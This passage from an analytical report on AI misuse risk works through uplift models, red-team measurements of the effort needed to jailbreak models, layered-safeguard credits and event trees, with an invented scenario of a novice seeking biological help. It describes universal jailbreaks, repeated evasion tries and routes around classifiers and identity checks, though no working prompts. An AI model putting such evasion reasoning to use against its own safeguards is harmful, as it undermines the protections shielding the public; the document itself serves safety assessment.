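Experts estimate the chance of success for a given amount of time, both with the unguarded model and with no model at all (p_none). They also estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the harm per success (D), and how long different people would keep trying. Then

uplift = a × D × (average p_safeguarded − average p_none)

where the averages are over the time people are willing to spend. (The paper's printed equation for the world without the model uses the unguarded curve, which appears to be a slip.)

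### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some harmful project, and each can use one answer a day. Getting past the safeguards takes two extra days per answer, so a month's work takes three months. The last column therefore shows the chance of success a person would have with the unguarded model in a third of the time.

| Time the person will spend | People per year | Success with no model | Success with unguarded model | Success with safeguards |
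|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 15 | 0 | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 5 | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.45 |

The unguarded model adds 2.2 successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.25, so the safeguards reduce the added risk by a factor of about 9. If each success does $100 million of damage, the safeguarded model still adds $25 million of expected damage a year.

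The uplift depends on the shape of the evasion curve as well as its height. Suppose attackers instead spend two months finding a universal jailbreak, which then works every time. The first 30 answers still take 60 days of evasion, so a test that stopped there would give the same result as before. But someone who persists for a year now gets ten months of unguarded help. If that help gives them a 17% chance of success, the uplift is 0.8 successes a year, more than three times the earlier figure.

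Taken literally, the equation can also give a negative uplift. If evading the safeguards took nine extra days per answer, a year of effort would achieve only as much as about 36 days with the unguarded model, which gives a roughly 1% chance of success. People have a 4% chance without any model, so they would presumably stop using the guarded one. An analyst should use whichever chance is higher.

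### How far to trust the estimate

This method doesn't require the safeguards that red-teamers attack together to be independent. If one trick defeats both the refusals and the classifiers, the time to fulfil requests falls. The main assumptions are about people, and one is that the red team is at least as capable as the novices it represents.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of tester matters. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous domain. Against Grok 4.5, a random search found 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 candidates, while experts found 385 among 500. The experts' success rate was 12 times higher for Grok 4.5 and about 26 times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer with a mediocre red team could therefore overestimate the effort needed to jailbreak its model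 by a factor of ten or more. Clymer and colleagues want developers to hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them for success, let them buy jailbreaks on black markets, and exclude anyone with shares in the company.

The uplift model also makes six simplifying assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false but think a developer can make them conservative. One is that the number of attempts is fixed. A capable model might encourage more people to try, and Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, allows for this by doubling the share of science graduates who would attempt an attack once AI could coach them. The result also depends on the estimate of how long people would keep trying. If ten people in the example, rather than five, would keep going for a year, and five fewer would give up after a month, the uplift rises from 0.25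 to 0.35 even though the safeguards are the same.

Experts have a mixed record on such estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core tasks. The median forecast was 27%. Virologists did worst, at 40%, and people with a strong forecasting record did best, at 16%. For the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

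Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants in an earlier survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

The safety case also assumes that the developer responds quickly enough when a jailbreak leaks, and it allows one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In an example simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices still have a lot of work to do. A one-month response therefore seems reasonable for a long biological project, but it is too slow for cyberattacks, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network in about five hours.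 The paper leaves such fast harms as an open problem.

The developer also has to hear about the jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

A harder problem is deciding what the world without the model contains. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as what a model adds beyond conventional tools, but a developer could instead include its competitors' models in the baseline. Suppose two companies offer equally capable unguarded models. Removing either one changes nothing, because attackers can use the other, so each company can report an uplift of zero while the two together add 2.2 successes a year. The baseline should leave out all comparable models when setting a limit on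 total harm, but include competitors' models when deciding whether to release one more.

People writing a safety case may also be tempted to argue for the answer they want. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises this concern, but also says that safety cases make researchers state their assumptions. The analysts who "cooked" their numbers with conditional modifiers showed that LOPA has the same weakness.

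### Effort as a measure of protection

A developer can use the first half of the method without the uplift model by reporting how much time or money it takes to defeat the safeguards. A success rate alone can mislead when attempts are cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a model that solved one hacking challenge only 1.7% of the time, but at an expected cost of just $224 per success.

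For safeguards, *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) models the time red teamers take to find the first jailbreak, using survival analysis, which medical researchers use for time until death or relapse. This method can include testers who ran out of time before succeeding. If one tester succeeds after 10 hours and another runs out of time after 40, averaging only the successes gives 10 hours, although the second result shows that a jailbreak can take much longer.

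Outsiders can measure the effort needed to break the safeguards by testing the public product. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its methods would cost at least $14,000. A better method might cost less, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it for almost nothing.

### Risk models that start from full access

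Later quantitative models have mostly estimated what happens after an attacker gets the AI's help. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the risk organisation SaferAI, model nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one,

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues estimate each factor with and without AI. Nine experts provided the estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, and language models playing the part of experts provided them for the other eight scenarios. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the models did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

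They assume that attackers have full access to the AI, but suggest that later versions could multiply their risk estimate by the chance of getting past the safeguards. That chance would have to differ between attackers, because a skilled group is more likely both to get past the safeguards and to succeed afterwards. Using one average for everyone would underestimate the risk.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and add a factor for how the developer releases the model. Public access counts as 1, restricted access as less, and downloadable weights possibly as more. For a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that harmful use would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year. In LOPA terms, the safeguards would need a credit of about 67.

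That form of answer is useful because the developer can see from it how much protection to demonstrate. But the number is weak, because it depends on an estimate of $500 billion for the annual cost of cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the added harm scales with that figure, the range alone moves the required credit from about 13 to 133. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, and found the evidence on biological risk too thin to produce a number.

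### Whole-stack tests and layer credits

To decide whether a product is safe enough to release, a whole-stack test gives a more usable number than measuring layers separately, provided the attackers resemble those in the scenario. It measures the safeguards' joint effect directly. But when the safeguards are so strong that no attacker succeeds, the test gives only a lower bound on the effort needed to defeat them. Measuring layers separately doesn't avoid this problem because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, the correlation between two safeguards is undefined if one of them never fails in the test.

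Crediting layers one by one exposes a missing safeguard better than testing the complete product does. An analyst who has to list each layer and find evidence for it will notice the gap, while a test of the complete product can hide it, as with the failed refusals in the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Expert estimates for a whole package of measures have the same limitation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models' weights private and prevented jailbreaks, and governments required DNA suppliers to screen orders. The package would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, but we can't tell from these figures what the risk would be if the screening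 law failed to pass.

| | Layer credits | Whole-stack test with uplift model |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Frequency of harm, valid if the layers are independent | Added harm from one kind of attacker |
| Missing or broken safeguard | Usually visible | Hidden if another safeguard compensates |
| What outsiders can check without the developer's help | Very little | The effort needed to get past the safeguards |
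| What outsiders can dispute but not measure | Number of attackers | Number of attackers, their persistence and their chance of success |

Outsiders need the developer's help to apply either method to trusted access. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would have to see, including how often identity checks accept the wrong people, users get past monitoring, and intruders take over accounts.

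### Event trees

An event tree keeps the layers separate without assuming that they are independent. The analyst starts with an attempt and draws a branch at each safeguard, one for stopping the attempt and one for letting it through. The probability at each branch applies only to attempts that got that far. Multiplying along the path gives

P(all three fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed)

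This calculation is exact, however strongly the safeguards depend on each other. Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success in much the same way, by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has. Righetti applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Someone who has managed the laboratory work is probably unusually capable, so he gives that person a higher chance of overcoming the remaining obstacles than he gives novices in general.

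Suppose, again with invented numbers, that refusals and classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests when tested separately, and account review misses 50%.

| Safeguard | Miss rate on all harmful requests | Miss rate on requests that got that far | Requests left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| Classifiers | 10% | 40% | 40 |
| Account review | 50% | 75% | 30 |

Multiplying the separate miss rates gives 5 requests in 1,000, for a credit of 200. The tree gives 30 in 1,000, for a credit of 33. The tree also shows that the classifiers reduce the remaining risk by a factor of only 2.5, which a test of the whole stack would not show.

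The extra detail requires more data, because each safeguard leaves fewer attempts for testing the next. The developer would have to start with 2,500 requests for 100 to reach account review. The attackers also have to adapt to the complete stack, or the tree will apply only to a fixed list of prompts. The developer can then check the tree against a test of the whole stack. If the tree predicts that 3% of requests get through and the attackers get 10% through, at least one of the branch probabilities is wrong for those attackers.

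## What does the calculation give for one misuse scenario?

A novice with no laboratory training wants to carry out a harmful biological project and needs months of help from an AI model. The model runs on the developer's servers and is protected by refusal training, an input classifier, an output classifier and identity checks. Even with the model's help, the novice must overcome obstacles outside the AI system, such as a lack of laboratory skill. The analyst wants to estimate how many such people a year will get the help and complete the project.

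Every input below is an assumption chosen to show the arithmetic, not an estimate of real risk. A real estimate would be very hard to defend. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for anyone to check any part of the calculation, whereas an analyst of cybercrime can correct a bad guess against breach reports and similar records.

We assume 10 serious attempts a year. Each attempt is one person's project, not one request, and lasts more than two weeks, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. We also assume that the developer will release the model only if it expects fewer than 0.001 successes a year, or one in 1,000 years.

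### Two versions of the same calculation

The naive version credits every safeguard separately. The strict version applies the LOPA criteria. The figures are PFDs, except in the last row.

| Safeguard or obstacle | Naive version | Strict version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.1 | 0.1 for all three AI safeguards together | Not independent |
| Input classifier | 0.1 | Included above | Not independent |
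| Output classifier | 0.1 | Included above | Not independent |
| Identity checks | 0.1 | 1 | Not audited |
| Outside obstacles | 0.01 | 0.1 | Not independent of the model's help |
| Successes a year from 10 attempts | 0.00001 | 0.1 | |

The naive calculation gives one success in 100,000 years, which is 100 times below the developer's limit, while the strict calculation gives one in ten years, which is 100 times above it. Treating the three AI safeguards as one layer accounts for a factor of 100 in the difference, and the other two changes account for a factor of 10 each.

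The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) argues, correctly, that current techniques for managing AI risk all have flaws but that layering them can give much stronger protection. That claim doesn't quantify the improvement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives an illustrative calculation for users who tell a model to ignore its instructions. If the model stops 60% of these attacks, an input classifier 70% and an output filter 50%, the naive calculation is that 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% get through.

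Darapaneni and colleagues explain that this multiplication fails when layers share a weakness. For example, two classifiers that can't process a language will both miss an attack written in it. They still consider the multiplication a good starting point because it reveals attacks that only one layer can stop. In their example, an input classifier barely helps when the malicious instruction is in a document that the model retrieves later.

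### Why the strict version gives less credit

Refusal training and the two classifiers fail the independence criterion because they all judge the same conversation and the developer has not measured how often all three miss the same request. The analyst doesn't have to prove why the three safeguards fail together, a task Alotaibi and Ahmed found difficult even for two probes that read the same network.

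Buying one of the classifiers from another company would not automatically restore the credit. Yang cites earlier research in which models from different companies agreed on most of the cases that both got wrong.

Counting the three as one layer may understate their protection, since they probably don't always fail together. If they counted as 1.5 independent layers, roughly in line with Yang's results for AI judges, their joint miss rate would be 0.1^1.5, or about 0.03, which would give 0.03 successes a year. An analyst could also borrow the rule, as Kenexis states it, that a plant's ordinary control system can appear at most twice in a scenario. Two credits, each reducing the frequency by a factor of 10, would give 0.01 successes a year, still ten times the developer's limit.

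The identity checks fail the auditability requirement because nobody has tested them with false applications and published the results. Bridges and colleagues give a layer no credit if its owner doesn't maintain it well enough to achieve the claimed PFD, and they require auditable records.

A developer might ask for a PFD of 0.1 until an audit is complete, as the guideline committee allowed for relief valves with an isolation valve beside them. But the committee had data on valves from several companies, and there is no comparable record for AI accounts. A more basic problem in this scenario is that a check that only confirms who someone is would let in a novice with a genuine passport and no criminal record, even if the check worked perfectly.

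The naive PFD of 0.01 for the outside obstacles describes a novice working alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) identifies the skill needed for complex procedures as one of the main barriers for novices. But everyone who reaches this step already has the model's help, so the strict version assumes that one in ten gets past the obstacles, a PFD of 0.1.

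A low figure for one obstacle can also be misleading if there are several ways around it. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of these routes works. With three independent routes, each with a 4% chance of success, that chance is 1 − 0.96³, or about 12%. An analyst who considered only one route would underestimate the overall chance by a factor of about three.

Bridges and colleagues would probably object that 0.1 is still too generous. They advise against any conditional modifier that nobody can validate, and omitting this one would raise the result to 1 success a year. That seems too strict for a scenario that ends with a completed project, because it assumes every novice who gets good advice will succeed.

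Both versions count every success in which the model helped, including any that would have happened without it. Without the model, ten novices would succeed 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 times a year. In the strict version, one of the ten gets help and contributes 0.1 successes. If the nine whom the safeguards stop carry on alone, they contribute another 0.09. The total is then 0.19, which is 0.09 more than without the model.

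The calculation also treats each step as a complete success or failure. If a classifier blocks a novice after 15 useful answers, the person is still listed as stopped in the table, although those answers may make the remaining work easier. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges the same weakness in its models of cyberattacks. It suggests modelling steps jointly when partial success at one can affect later ones.

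### Changing one safeguard at a time

Analysts often test a result by varying the inputs to see how much it changes. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the fuel depot studies they reviewed had apparently not done this. One study had, but it varied only one input.

Such a test wouldn't reveal the problem with the naive version. If the analyst changes any one of the five PFDs by a factor of ten, the result stays between 0.000001 and 0.0001 successes a year. Even the highest of these is a tenth of the developer's limit and a thousandth of the strict result. The result here therefore depends much more on the rules for deciding what earns credit than on any plausible change in one safeguard.

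Suppose the developer cuts its output classifier's miss rate by a factor of ten. The naive result immediately falls by the same factor, but the strict result stays at 0.1 until somebody tests the three AI safeguards together and shows that their joint miss rate has fallen. If the joint miss rate has also fallen by a factor of ten, the strict result becomes 0.01.

The number of attempts is at least as uncertain as any PFD, but it scales both results by the same factor. With 100 attempts a year, the naive result would be 0.0001 and the strict result would be 1, which is still 10,000 times higher.

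### Twenty tries and a shared jailbreak

So far, each novice has had only one try at the AI safeguards. If each makes 20 independent tries and the combined layer still has a PFD of 0.1 per try, the chance that at least one try works is 0.88. The result then rises to 10 × 0.88 × 0.1, or about 0.9 successes a year.

The calculation assumes that each try is a new way around the safeguards and that once one works, it keeps working for the rest of the project. If the novice had to start again for every answer, each answer would take ten requests on average. A project that needed 30 answers would take about 300 requests, most of them blocked, and many novices would give up or lose their accounts.

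With a universal jailbreak that all ten novices can use, the combined layer has a PFD of 1 and the result is 1 success a year. That is only slightly worse than 0.9, because the layer already gave little protection against 20 tries. However, the jailbreak helps everyone at once, whereas the uplift model by Clymer and colleagues treats attempts as independent. Their simulation of a sudden jailbreak also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try.

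Relaxing that last assumption makes a large difference. Suppose a universal jailbreak is available in one year out of ten, and each novice gets one try in the other years. The long-run average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 successes a year. If news of the jailbreak also raises the number of attempts that year from 10 to 100, the average rises to about 1.1, and nearly all the successes occur in years with a jailbreak.

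These figures would be lower if the developer patched the jailbreak quickly, since a project that takes months may outlast it. But patching would do little to stop a novice who could find a new jailbreak after each fix.

### Adding a check that doesn't depend on the prompt

The developer can regain some credit by adding a check that a jailbreak doesn't defeat. For example, an outside body could confirm that each applicant has relevant training and a legitimate employer before the developer gives them access to the model. If auditors regularly submitted false applications and the body accepted at most one in ten, the check could have a PFD of 0.1.

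| What the novice can do | PFD of the AI safeguards | Successes a year without the check | Successes a year with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try once | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Try 20 times | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Use a shared universal jailbreak | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The credential check reduces the result by a factor of ten in every row, including the last, where better classifiers would help only if they stopped the jailbreak. But the check has to apply to the whole account. If the developer asked for credentials only when a classifier recognised a question as biology, a disguised question could avoid both the classifier and the check.

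A PFD of 0.1 may be cautious for a novice. Anterola and colleagues assume in their model of cyber risk that trusted access reduces harm from the least skilled attackers by a factor of 1,000, but harm from state attackers by a factor of only about 11. They describe these figures as targets for an audit to test, not as measurements.

Fixed rules can also help. The rule filter that Yang tested made quite different mistakes from the AI judges, but it missed about half of the dangerous actions outside its scope. A similar filter with a PFD of 0.5 would cut the strict result from 0.1 to 0.05, but it would do nothing against someone who knew the rules. A rule that limits the number of tries is more promising because it doesn't depend on recognising dangerous biology. If the developer closes an account after three blocked tries, and each person can have only one account, the chance of getting through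 falls from 0.88 to 0.27.

Auditors could easily test such a limit. With both the outside check and the three-try limit, the result is 10 × 0.1 × 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.03 successes a year. That is far below 0.9 but still about 30 times the developer's limit.

### The same model with downloadable weights

If the developer publishes the model's weights, the novice can run the model without the classifiers or identity checks, and can probably find a copy that somebody has trained not to refuse. All the AI safeguards then have a PFD of 1. Only the outside obstacles remain, so the result is 10 × 0.1 = 1 success a year.

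That matches the result for the hosted model with a universal jailbreak, but the developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded or add an outside check later. Publishing the weights may also cause more harm than hosted access. Anterola and colleagues assume it doubles cyber risk, because people can copy the model, retrain it and build it into other tools. Doubling the result here would give 2 successes a year, although their factor is a guess and may not apply to biology.

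The downloadable model exceeds the limit even in the naive calculation, which credits refusal training at 0.1 and the outside obstacles at 0.01 and gives 0.01 successes a year. The naive and strict results differ by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000, because there are fewer safeguards to count wrongly.

If filtering the training data left the model no more useful to novices than a search engine, the PFD of the outside obstacles would return to 0.01. The ten novices would succeed 0.1 times a year, as they would without any model. This would hold only as long as nobody restored the missing knowledge to the model or supplied it in a conversation.

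An equally capable downloadable model also limits what the hosted model's safeguards can achieve. In the strict version, the safeguards stop nine of the ten novices. If all nine switch to the downloadable model, they add 0.9 successes a year to the hosted model's 0.1. The hosted model's developer can still correctly report 0.1 for its own product, but the total across both models is 1, the same as if the safeguards had stopped nobody.
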